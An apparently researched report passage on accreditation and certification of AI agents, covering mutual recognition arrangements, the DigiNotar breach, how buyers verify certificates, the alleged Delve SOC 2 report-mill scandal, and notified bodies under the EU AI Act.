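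Global ACI made concessions in a draft constitution that gives national law precedence and bars the organisation from competing in the market, with a vote planned for 18 June 2026 (EA, *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly*, 2026). Germany was slower to commit. Its accreditation body, DAkkS, had sent a letter of intent in December 2025 but attended the April meetings only as an observer, and the final decision rests with the German economics ministry (DAkkS, 2026).

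### What a regulator has to accept

Global ACI's arrangement and a treaty between governments are both abbreviated MRA, and sellers of certificates do not always distinguish between them. The difference matters most to a regulator, who may have to accept a foreign certificate under a treaty but not under the arrangement.

The arrangement places obligations on accreditation bodies. In the text that ILAC (2022) used for laboratories, each signatory agrees to treat the others' accreditations as equivalent, to encourage users in its country to accept results from laboratories the others have accredited, and to investigate the others' complaints about laboratories it has accredited itself. The signatories also acknowledge that the arrangement creates no obligations with "binding effect in domestic or international law". DAkkS takes the same view of Global ACI's arrangement, and says that recognition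 follows only if a law or a contract refers to the arrangement.

In a mutual recognition agreement, by contrast, governments make promises to each other. *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, a stocktaking of such agreements for the OECD by Pelkmans and co-authors, includes a case study of the 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union. The two sides kept their own product rules, but each agreed to accept assessments by bodies the other had designated in listed sectors, which include telecommunications equipment and recreational craft but not AI. An American laboratory could test a radio against European rules, and European authorities had to accept the result.

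Within the EU, a third instrument, Regulation 765/2008, requires national authorities to accept accreditations from any member state's accreditation body that has passed EA's peer evaluation, as well as certificates issued under those accreditations.

| Instrument | Parties | What a regulator must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Global ACI's recognition arrangement | Accreditation bodies | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the arrangement |
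| Mutual recognition agreement | Governments | Assessments by the bodies the other government designates, in the listed sectors |
| Regulation 765/2008 | EU member states | Accreditations by peer-evaluated national bodies in the EU, and certificates issued under them |

Perry Johnson Laboratory Accreditation, an American body that had signed ILAC's arrangement, accredited an Italian laboratory. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled in case C-142/20 that such an accreditation could not replace one from the national body. DAkkS asked the European Commission whether the new organisation, Global ACI, would change this. The Commission replied in January 2025 that the regulation's duty of recognition did not extend to agreements under Global ACI. A German company may therefore accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a body accredited by ANAB, but the regulation does not oblige a German authority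 to do so.

### One national body or several competitors

Regulation 765/2008 is part of a 2008 package that EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes as the common framework for EU product law. Each member state may have only one national accreditation body, which must not seek profit or compete with other accreditation bodies. A certifier normally has to apply to the body in the country where it is established. In the United States, several private accreditation bodies, including ANAB and IAS, compete with each other, and a government agency decides which of them to accept for each programme.

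The argument for a single accreditation body is that certifiers cannot shop around for a more lenient one. If an assessor finds that a certifier's auditors do not understand AI agents, the certifier has to train them or hire others, because it has no rival accreditation body to turn to. The public also knows whom to blame. DAkkS adds the legal argument that accreditation is an exercise of official authority, and that accreditation bodies are exempt from competition law only for that reason.

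The case for competition is that a monopoly leaves a certifier with no alternative if its national body is slow or incompetent, and the same is true for a new industry that needs an accreditation programme. Both ANAB and the Dutch body, RvA, were well ahead of UKAS on AI. ANAB's early start seems to support the case for competition, but RvA has a national monopoly, so competition was not necessary for speed.

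Giving one national accreditation body a monopoly does not guarantee rigour either. UKAS was the sole British body under the same regulation when it dealt with the certifier of the Grenfell cladding. According to a policy paper in the Dutch official publications (Officiële Bekendmakingen), the quality of national accreditation bodies still differs within the EU. A multinational certifier can exploit these differences to some extent by seeking accreditation through a subsidiary in another member state. The European rule therefore prevents the easiest way of shopping for an accreditation body, but large companies can still use a more expensive one.

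On balance, a single accreditation body seems better than several competing ones for a field as new as AI agents, because few buyers could tell a strict body from a lenient one and competition would tend to reward leniency. This advantage depends on somebody checking that the single body does its work properly, and for technical matters peer evaluation largely does this. EA (2025) has asked the Commission to preserve the regulation's foundations in the coming revision and to explicitly account for AI and other emerging sectors. In May 2026 the Commission still planned to publish a draft of the new law, the European Product Act, in the third quarter of the year.

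### Where the chain ends

Evaluators from other regions examine each regional group every four years. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* scheduled EA's evaluation for the second half of 2026. No outside body accredits Global ACI. IAF used to say that its mark made a certificate "traceable to the highest authority", but that authority was an association of the accreditation bodies themselves.

In any system of checking, the chain of examiners must continue forever, loop back on itself, or end with someone people trust, or at least obey, without a further certificate. Peer evaluation makes the chain loop. A state can end it because its government can appoint and dismiss an accreditation body, and answers to courts and voters for those decisions. Users can also end it by refusing certificates they do not trust, if they know enough to judge which ones to refuse.

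Adding layers before the end of the chain brings less than one might expect. Suppose that a rigorous accreditation body has a 40% chance of catching a lax certifier within five years, that a slack one has a 10% chance, and that 70% of bodies are rigorous. The average chance of catching the certifier is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%.

If peer evaluation raises the share of rigorous bodies to 85%, the overall chance rises to 35.5%. If evaluation of the regional groups then raises that share to 88%, the overall chance reaches 36.4%. Without either layer, enough extra witness audits to raise the rigorous bodies' own chance from 40% to 50% would bring the overall chance to 38%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a check several steps from the product can improve the result only through every step in between.

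Some scholars doubt that the extra layers mainly serve to detect problems. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditors who could no longer inspect an organisation's work directly began inspecting its systems of control instead. In Power's account, organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit, the audit reassures people, and a scandal leads to demands for more auditing. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit fits this description closely, since it examines the system that governs the agents, and each layer above it examines another system. However, Power drew largely on British companies and public services, and did not measure whether audited organisations performed better or worse than others.

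Allison Loconto and Lawrence Busch, in *Standards, Techno-economic Networks, and Playing Fields* (2010), treat standard-setting, certification and accreditation as a single "tripartite standards regime" and argue that it helps create the global market it appears only to police. Early AI certification gives this view some support, because accreditation bodies in Canada and the United States were opening a market for certificates before the standard for the certifiers was finished. Ingrid Gustafsson and Kristina Tamm Hallström's study of eco-labels, *Hyper-organized Eco-labels* (2018), is more concerned with responsibility. In their account, doubt about one organisation leads to the addition of another, which people can also doubt, and it becomes hard to say who should answer for a bad label.

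Jean-Pierre Galland's *Big Third-Party Certifiers and the Construction of Transnational Regulation* (2017) presents the largest certification companies, which sit in the middle of the chain, as helping to make the rules as well as applying them. The German objection to giving certifiers a vote in Global ACI reflects the same worry about this dual role. If certifiers help govern the organisation at the top, the accreditation bodies are overseen by one another and also by the companies they are supposed to examine.

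Peer evaluation is probably good at enforcing a minimum, such as qualified staff, working procedures and separate decision-makers. There is much less reason to expect it to expose a respected member whose assessors are too trusting. Peers do have the standing and a reason to object. The arrangement treats all signatories' accreditations as equal, so a lax body abroad devalues what a strict one offers, and the strict one's staff are among the few people able to recognise poor work. In the quarrel over Global ACI, 41 accreditation bodies forced a world organisation to redraft its constitution, but their complaint concerned their own legal position. A body that complains about a colleague's shoddy assessments bears the whole burden of the dispute, while the benefit is spread over more than a hundred members, and the colleague may join the team at the accuser's next evaluation.

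### DigiNotar and the browser makers

The web has a chain of certificates that ends with companies acting for users. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the site controls its web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if its signatures lead back to a "root" on a list supplied by the maker of the browser or the operating system. Each maker decides who belongs on its list under rules called a root programme, which require regular outside audits.

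DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority on these lists, and outside auditors had certified it against the relevant European standard. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over its systems and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the browser makers. In late August a user in Iran reported that Google's browser, Chrome, had rejected that certificate. Chrome could detect it because the browser had a built-in list of the authorities Google used for its own sites.

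*Operation Black Tulip* (2011), an interim report by the security company Fox-IT, counted 531 false certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which probably allowed someone to read their users' email. Fox-IT also found a weak administrator password, outdated software and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. The audits had not led anyone to correct these faults.

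On 29 August Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced that they were withdrawing trust from DigiNotar. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first made an exception for certificates that DigiNotar issued under the government's root, but dropped it a few days later when the government could no longer vouch for them. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September. By comparison, a certifier that loses ANAB's accreditation has up to 90 days to withdraw its clients' certificates.

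The browser makers could act so fast because they controlled the software that checks certificates. Once they had updated it, a DigiNotar certificate stopped working whether or not its owner agreed. This power is dangerous too, because a few companies hold it and no one accredits them either. Google now runs its own certificate authority while deciding which competitors Chrome will trust. Removing an authority also harms website owners who did nothing wrong, which makes it tempting to spare the largest authorities.

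Large buyers, insurers and the online marketplaces that sell AI agents could keep similar lists of certifiers they accept, but the lists would be harder to enforce. Chrome caught the false Google certificate by comparing it with a list, but no quick comparison can show that a certifier passed an agent it should have failed. After DigiNotar, Google also promoted public logs in which anyone can search for certificates issued in error, and since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them. Accreditation has no such logs because accreditation bodies keep their assessment reports confidential. A marketplace would therefore have to gather its own evidence to remove a careless certifier from its list.

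## How to trace a certificate to its source and recognise a false one

A buyer of AI agents usually has only a PDF or a badge on a vendor's website and must check it by hand, whereas browsers check web certificates automatically. Most of the records needed are free online. The buyer should first ask for the certificate itself, because a badge usually leaves out the scope, the dates and the certificate number.

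### Six checks, in order

The vendor's legal name should be the same on the certificate and in the contract. A group may obtain a certificate for its American parent company but sell through an Irish subsidiary that the auditors never visited. The certifier's legal name also matters, because a brand such as A-LIGN may cover more than one company. Even when the names match, the vendor may leave the monitoring of its agents to a contractor outside the certified organisation.

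The buyer next checks which system the certificate covers. On a management system certificate, it looks for the product line, sites and form of hosting it intends to use. On a product certificate for an agent, it compares the version, underlying model, tools and permissions with those the vendor is offering. The buyer can ask the vendor for a written list of changes since the audit, but the vendor may leave something out.

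The third thing to check is the dates. If the certifier suspends a three-year certificate in its second year, the PDF on the vendor's website still shows the original expiry date. A buyer should therefore ask when the last surveillance audit took place and what the certifier decided. The date of issue also matters, because the certifier's accreditation may have started after that date or ended before it.

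The buyer then looks up the certifier in the accreditation body's directory and opens its schedule, the document that sets out its scope. The schedule must list ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier long accredited for information security may have no accreditation for AI. The certificate should also name the accreditation body or carry its mark, because an accredited certifier can issue unaccredited certificates too. These checks can't show whether the auditors assessed this client well.

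A few certifiers can found an "international accreditation board" and accredit one another. A buyer can rule this out by checking that the accreditation body is a signatory to Global ACI's recognition arrangement for the right type of accreditation. Even then, the recognition may not cover ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's does not, according to its own list.

Finally, the buyer confirms the certificate with someone other than the vendor. Many certifiers have a searchable register, and IAF launched CertSearch, a worldwide database of accredited management system certificates. The certificate number, company, scope and status in the register should match the PDF. It is safer to reach the register through the accreditation body's directory than through a link or QR code on the certificate, because a forger can also set up a fake register. If the entry is missing, the certifier may only have been slow to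 add it, and an email to the certifier should clear this up. A matching entry proves that the certifier issued the certificate, but doesn't prove that the certifier had good reason to issue it.

### What false claims look like

The American accreditation body IAS publishes a list, *False Claims of Accreditation*, of organisations that have misused its name. In August 2026 the list had 47 entries, going back to December 2019. None mentions ISO/IEC 42001, but the same tricks would work for AI certificates.

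Seven entries concern organisations that kept using the mark after IAS suspended or cancelled their accreditation, or after it ended in some other way. A Californian calibration company lost its accreditation in October 2019 and still had the mark on its website in March 2026. A certifier in Malaysia was still issuing certificates with the mark in May 2023, eleven months after its accreditation ended. These claims are easy to believe because they used to be true, and a search for the company's name will find old evidence that supports them. A check of the current directory quickly shows that they are out of date.

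Only one entry describes a certificate outside the certifier's accredited scope, but it is probably the most relevant to AI. In November 2025 IAS learned that QSI Cert Co., of Riyadh, had issued a food company an ISO 22000 (food safety management) certificate with the IAS and IAF symbols on it. QSI was not accredited for that standard. A buyer who checked only whether IAS had ever accredited QSI could have missed the problem. Many certifiers now entering the AI market are already accredited for information security, so they could easily repeat the mistake, or the deception, with ISO/IEC 42001.

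Other organisations use somebody else's accreditation number. A Chinese certifier put the number of a separate, accredited company on its certificates. A Croatian one used the number of an American organisation that had itself lost its accreditation. An Indonesian institute displayed a fraudulent accreditation certificate bearing a laboratory's customer number. In each case the number was real, so the buyer has to check that the directory lists it under the organisation's name and country.

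Most of the remaining organisations never had any connection with IAS. They include a Texan house builder, two gambling websites and a Turkish company that printed the logo on packets of surgical masks. Not all of them meant to deceive. An Indian testing company told IAS that its use of the logo was unintentional, and a training academy in Istanbul held a genuine certificate from an IAS-accredited certifier but wrongly displayed the IAS logo beside it. A name on the list is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove fraud.

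The absence of a name from the list proves even less. IAS discovered one false claim because somebody wrote to ask whether a consultancy was really accredited. It also says it removes entries once an organisation has corrected the problem. It usually asks the offender to remove the mark, but an organisation with no accreditation to lose can ignore the request.

### The separate chain behind a SOC 2 report

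A state board of accountancy licenses the accounting firm that signs a SOC 2 report. The AICPA writes the standards for the work and runs a peer review programme, in which other accountants examine a sample of the firm's engagements. The licence covers accountancy in general and has no schedule like the one that limits a certifier to particular standards, so a buyer cannot look up whether anyone has found the firm competent to examine a cloud system or an AI agent.

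A buyer can check whether the firm's state licence is active, whether the firm takes part in peer review, and what its last review concluded. SOC2Auditors, an anonymous guide to the market, warns that the AICPA's directory is a list of members, not a certification of quality. Sellers sometimes call a firm "AICPA-accredited", but the AICPA does not accredit firms the way ANAB accredits certifiers.

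According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), an enrolled firm is reviewed once every three years. A new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols, according to Pearlman in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. The firm can therefore truthfully advertise that it is enrolled and sign reports for a year and a half before another accountant looks at any of them. If its owners close it and open another, they may be able to restart the period. Pearlman works for a company that sells vendor-risk software, but the point follows from the timetable.

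State boards can discipline a licensed accountant only if they learn of the bad work. *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*, from the boards' national association, NASBA, describes how cases often begin with an accountant's conduct before a federal agency such as the tax authority or the securities regulator. SOC 2 reports normally go only to the vendor's customers and other specified readers, so a board is likely to depend on complaints, and a customer who sees only one report that looks fine has little reason to complain.

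Software has made these weaknesses more serious. Dozens of companies sell tools that collect evidence for a SOC 2 examination, and some refer their customers to a network of accounting firms, often small ones. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (1 February 2026) quotes an auditor who said that any five reports from certain firms would be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". The auditor works for a competitor of those firms and had a reason to criticise them, but within seven weeks an anonymous writer made the same complaint about hundreds of leaked reports.

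### The Delve case

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. On the AWS marketplace, it also advertises preparation for ISO 42001. The company went through Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, and raised $32 million in July 2025. It claimed more than 1,000 customers, according to Sherry's report *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine Inc.

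On 18 March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those customers published a long article about the company (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). The article described a Google spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to confidential audit reports for hundreds of clients. Several customers had compared notes after learning of the leak by email.

In the best-known allegation, described in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis of the leaked material found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, down to the grammatical mistakes. Of these reports, 259 were "Type II", meaning that the auditor gives an opinion on how well the controls worked over a period of months. All 259 allegedly contained word-for-word identical conclusions from the auditor, including a sentence with a word missing.

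DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. More than 99% of clients in the previous six months had allegedly used one of two firms, which DeepDelver called Indian "certification mills" operating through American shell companies. By this account, the software offered customers a risk assessment with ten default risks and ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and let them publish a security page before they had done any work. DeepDelver's employer accepted the inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. It paid $6,000, down from a first offer of $15,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included.

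Delve denies the allegations. It says that it supplies templates but does not fake evidence or sign reports, and that independent licensed firms examine the evidence and issue the results. It also denies steering customers to particular auditors, and told IANS that customers can choose their own. Its chief executive said the posts relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and alleged a smear campaign, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

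Templates could explain much of the similarity between the reports. Accountants use standard wording for their opinions, so two honest reports by the same firm will share many paragraphs. An auditor might even start with a draft in which every control passes and correct it as the evidence comes in. Templates are a weaker explanation for the 259 Type II reports, because over several months at 259 companies one would expect some controls to fail and some conclusions to change. Still, the similarity alone does not prove that nobody tested anything, and the claim that conclusions came before evidence depends on leaked files whose history outsiders cannot easily verify. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, stressed in May that the allegations were unproven, and Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still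 called them allegations that month.

Delve offered its customers free new audits, free penetration tests and formal letters from auditors to show their own clients. It also promised to label templates more clearly and to move its discussions with auditors into channels that customers could read. The new audits could help a customer whose controls were sound all along. However, Delve would introduce the auditor and the customer would pay nothing, so a cautious buyer might prefer an audit firm with no link to Delve.

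Sherry reported that some technology companies distanced themselves from Delve within days. By 9 April, Y Combinator had removed Delve from the programme, which one of the founders described as "parting ways", according to The Tech.

### What the authorities and courts have done

The accountants' institute, the AICPA, responded with a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, saying that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards or were not enrolled in peer review, and says it helps regulators deal with unlicensed firms, including by referring those firms to state boards. The notice gives no outcome. The AICPA has no comparable power over a software company, and Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* notes that there is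 no federal schedule of fines for bad SOC 2 work. The main penalties come through peer review, state boards and customers' contracts.

The AICPA also changed its advice to peer reviewers in May 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timetable looks unreasonably fast, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, and compare them. Work that produces identical reports, risk assessments and tests for different clients does not meet the standards. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of reviews involving SOC 2 work on 1 June.

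This is a real improvement, because copying is invisible in a single file. Suppose 30% of a firm's reports are copies of one template and the reviewer picks five at random from a large number. The chance of picking at least two copies is

1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 47%.

If half the reports are copies, it rises to 81%. With one file, it is zero in both cases. The new advice does not shorten the wait for a new firm's first review. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), the AICPA put a broader revision of the standards behind SOC 2 out for comment in February, before the Delve article, and had still not finished it on 22 August.

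Delve is also a defendant in a federal lawsuit about a data breach. In March 2026 attackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a software library from Berrie AI, and used them to breach Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models. The breach exposed data on more than 40,000 people, according to *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software. Contractors filed five suits against Mercor in the first week of April. One of them, which ComplianceHub.wiki lists as case 6:26-CV-00143-H, also names Berrie AI and Delve, on the basis that Delve had certified Berrie's compliance, though Delve says it does not certify anyone.

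The plaintiffs may find it hard to connect a faulty report to the theft. The attackers had stolen a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on a security scanner, and an honest auditor might have approved the same controls. If the claim succeeds, people who never bought or read a report could seek damages from a company that helped prepare it.

### Which checks would have worked

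If the allegations are true, a buyer who received one of these reports, or an ISO certificate obtained in the same way, before March 2026 could have used the tracing procedure to uncover some of the alleged conduct, but not the worst of it.

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Legal entity | No warning, because the document named the right company |
| System covered | A warning, if the buyer noticed that the description would fit almost any software company |
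| Dates | No warning, since a finished report does not show when somebody drafted the conclusions |
| Auditor's licence and peer review (SOC 2) | Would catch an unlicensed or unenrolled firm, but not a licensed firm awaiting its first review |
| Certifier's accreditation and the recognition arrangement (ISO) | Would catch a certifier without valid accreditation, but not an accredited one that signed without looking |
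| Public register | None exists for SOC 2 reports; for an ISO certificate, a register would have confirmed that the certifier issued it |

All of these checks concern where a document came from. They are poorly suited to finding the kind of misconduct centrally alleged against Delve, in which real firms signed real reports about work they had not done.

Comparing reports would have worked far better. A small buyer rarely has two reports from the same auditor, and confidentiality terms may stop it from pooling reports with other buyers. A bank with hundreds of software suppliers, or an insurer that covers them, may have dozens from one auditor. Ordinary software can find shared passages in a few minutes. The buyer should set aside the standard opinion and compare the parts that ought to differ, such as the description of the system, the risks and the test results.

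A buyer with only one report can ask the vendor for evidence of a few controls chosen at random. IANS advises companies to do this check on their own security pages, picking five to ten controls and confirming that the evidence exists. DeepDelver says that more than half of the measures on one such page were not in place. If half were missing, the chance that five random picks would all be sound is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The vendor could still fabricate the evidence, but it would have to get past a customer who is reading closely.

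A buyer can make the same request about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since software can fill in an AI risk assessment as easily as a security one. The buyer of a refund agent could ask for that agent's risk assessment, its latest test results and the record of one fault that the vendor found and corrected. If the risk assessment never mentions refunds, it probably wasn't written for that agent, which a buyer couldn't learn from any register.

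## When European law requires a notified body for an AI system

No European law requires vendors of AI agents to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. But EU law does require an outside assessment of certain products before sale, which only a notified body may carry out. The AI Act applies this requirement to some AI systems, but not to most agents that companies sell to other companies.

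### The model behind the law

The EU regulates toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods in a similar way. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes how this approach works and where AI fits it badly. All four authors work for DAkkS, so they know accreditation first-hand and also have a professional stake in it.

The law states in general terms the essential requirements a product must meet. European standards organisations then write harmonised standards, which set out those requirements in technical detail. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may depart from the standard, but must then show by other means that the product meets those requirements.

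The product must also be assessed, and a 2008 EU decision gives lawmakers eight procedures to choose from, called modules and lettered A to H. In module A the manufacturer does the assessment itself, while in module H a notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality assurance system. Each product law specifies which modules a manufacturer may use, and generally demands more outside involvement for more dangerous goods. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Under the AI Act, if a notified body took part, its number follows the mark, so a CE mark without a number means only that the provider itself has declared that its system complies.

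The Act applies this pattern to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of how they are used in one of the eight sensitive fields listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education and employment. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, for which an existing law already requires an outside assessment. The provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must meet requirements including those on risk management, data, human oversight and security. An agent that issues refunds for an online shop would normally fall into neither group, so nobody would have to assess it under these rules.

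### How a certifier becomes a notified body

Each member state needs at least one notifying authority, which examines certifiers, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the authority gets its name from notifying the Commission and the other member states that it has checked and designated a certifier.

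The certifier applies in the country where it is established. According to *Article 29*, in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act with amendments marked, the application describes the assessments and types of AI system for which the certifier claims competence. It also includes an accreditation certificate "where one exists". A certifier without one may send other documents to prove that it meets the requirements, so accreditation is preferred but not required.

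The accreditation must also suit the work, which under Annex VII of the Act includes examining both the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues report that EA recommends accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products. Accreditation for auditing AI management systems would therefore not normally be enough. But the recommendation is not binding, and under some product laws EA prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, provided the auditors also know the product. According to Springflod's *Article 32 Presumption of conformity with requirements relating to notified bodies*, if a certifier meets a harmonised standard for certifiers, authorities presume that it meets the Act's requirements as far as the standard covers them. Manufacturers that meet harmonised standards get the same benefit.

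The European Commission's *Article 31* lists the requirements for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do. They are also barred from conflicting activities, expressly including consultancy. The body must always have enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data. It must also carry liability insurance, unless the member state accepts liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act requires "appropriate" insurance but sets no minimum, so a buyer cannot assume that the policy would cover a large loss.

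A notified body may subcontract specific tasks, for example by hiring a laboratory to test whether masks and photographs can fool a face recognition system. According to *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, the provider must agree, the subcontractor must meet the requirements of Article 31, and the notified body remains fully responsible. The body has to publish a list of its subsidiaries but not of its subcontractors, so a buyer who wants to know who ran the tests has to ask.

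Once the authority has notified the others, they have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it rests on other documents, according to Article 30 as quoted by activeMind.legal. If nobody objects, the certifier may start work; otherwise the Commission consults those involved and decides. Two weeks is hardly enough to judge a certifier in another country, so in practice the other member states are trusting the accreditation body.

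Even an accredited certifier outside the EU may do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU. Under Article 39, the certifier must also meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU's agreement with the United States does not cover AI, so an American certifier accredited by ANAB would have to apply through a company established in a member state.

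### How a notified body loses its designation

An authority that has reason to doubt a notified body must investigate without delay and hear the body's views. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*, if the doubts prove correct, the authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, and the body has ten days to inform its clients. Within three months the authority must report to the Commission and the other member states on the certificates affected. It must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

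The other certificates remain valid for nine months after a withdrawal if a national authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and if another notified body takes responsibility in writing and completes its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The national authority can extend the nine months in steps of three months, by up to a year in total. This is much longer than ANAB's 90 days. It lets hospitals keep using a device despite the original notified body's failings, but a buyer who holds such a certificate should find out which body is now responsible for it.

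If a member state refuses to act against a poor notified body, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the body's designation. EA has no comparable power over certifiers.

### Who assesses which system

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed parts of the article in July 2026 and postponed the dates when the requirements begin to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* shows the old and new wording together.

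| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| System in one of the seven other fields of Annex III, such as hiring or education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
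| Product under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, lift or toy | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Product under a law in Section B, such as a vehicle, aircraft or machine | Depends on the product law, which must first take up the AI requirements | Depends on the product law |

Where harmonised standards are missing, the Commission can issue "common specifications", which serve the same purpose.

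### A hiring agent

An agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and invites the best ones to an interview is high-risk under the Act, because employment is one of the fields in Annex III. The Act exempts systems with a minor role, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people, as this one does.

Even so, the provider assesses the system alone. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark. No notified body can take part in this procedure. A vendor may still pay for a private certificate, but a vendor that advertises its hiring agent as "approved by a notified body under the AI Act" is claiming an approval that does not exist.

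Lawmakers limited outside assessment because certifiers had built up their experience on physical safety, whereas a hiring agent mainly threatens people's rights. The Act's recitals present this limit as suitable at least for an initial phase. The weakness of self-assessment is that rejected applicants bear the harm and rarely learn the cause. An employer may never notice that its agent wrongly turns away good candidates, so customers' complaints will not correct a provider that has assessed itself too leniently. Authorities can demand the documentation later, but by then the agent may have ranked many thousands of people.

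### A biometric identification system

Suppose that a company sells a system that compares the faces on a stadium's cameras with photographs of banned supporters, and that data protection law permits its use. The system identifies people at a distance, so it falls under biometrics. (A gate that only confirmed that a season-ticket holder was the person he or she claimed to be would not.)

A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess the system itself. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it needs a notified body. The European Union cited the delay in the standards as one reason for postponing the requirements. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body at once, but if they are complete, many may never hire one.

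Under Annex VII, the notified body can have full access to the provider's training and testing data where its task requires it. It can demand more tests, and must carry out suitable tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model and its parameters. But the assessment begins with documents written by the provider, and a body that is too easily satisfied may not look beyond them.

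The provider may choose any notified body with the right scope, including one in another member state. The French breast-implant maker PIP, for example, used a German one. Certifiers have less freedom, because EU law makes it hard for them to choose between accreditation bodies. The provider has no choice when the system needs an Annex VII assessment and the buyer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution. The market surveillance authority, which otherwise checks products already on sale, then acts as the notified body.

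### An agent inside a medical device

An insulin pump might contain an agent that reads a glucose sensor, predicts the patient's needs and sets the dose. Such a pump needs a notified body under the EU's medical device rules, and a wrong dose could kill, so the agent is high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks that the agent meets the Act's requirements in the same assessment. An agent that only reminded the patient to order supplies would not normally count as a safety component, because the amended Act excludes systems used solely for assistance or convenience unless their failure would endanger health.

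The amendments also address one criticism by Jacobs and colleagues, whose article went to press before the changes took effect. Jacobs and colleagues found that many product laws allow procedures in which nobody audits the provider's quality management system or returns to check it. This is a serious gap for an AI system, since the provider may keep changing the system after the sale. The new Article 43 adds an assessment of the quality management system and the surveillance rules from Annex VII to the procedure in the product law.

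Another of the paper's criticisms still holds. The AI Act relies on each product law to determine which goods are dangerous enough to need an outside assessment, and lawmakers wrote many of those rules without AI in mind. Custom-made medical devices, except for the riskiest class of implants, need no notified body. A custom-made program that advises doctors on treatment may therefore not count as high-risk, even if bad advice could cause a death. The paper adds that AI makes such personalised products more likely.

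Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards in full. A manufacturer that adds a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

An AI system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". If the manufacturer replaced the dosing agent's underlying model, it would probably have to return to the notified body, unless it had planned for the change and the body had already assessed the plan. The assessment route itself may also change, because the European Commission's (2025) proposal to reform the medical device rules would amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

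### What the 2026 amendments changed for notified bodies

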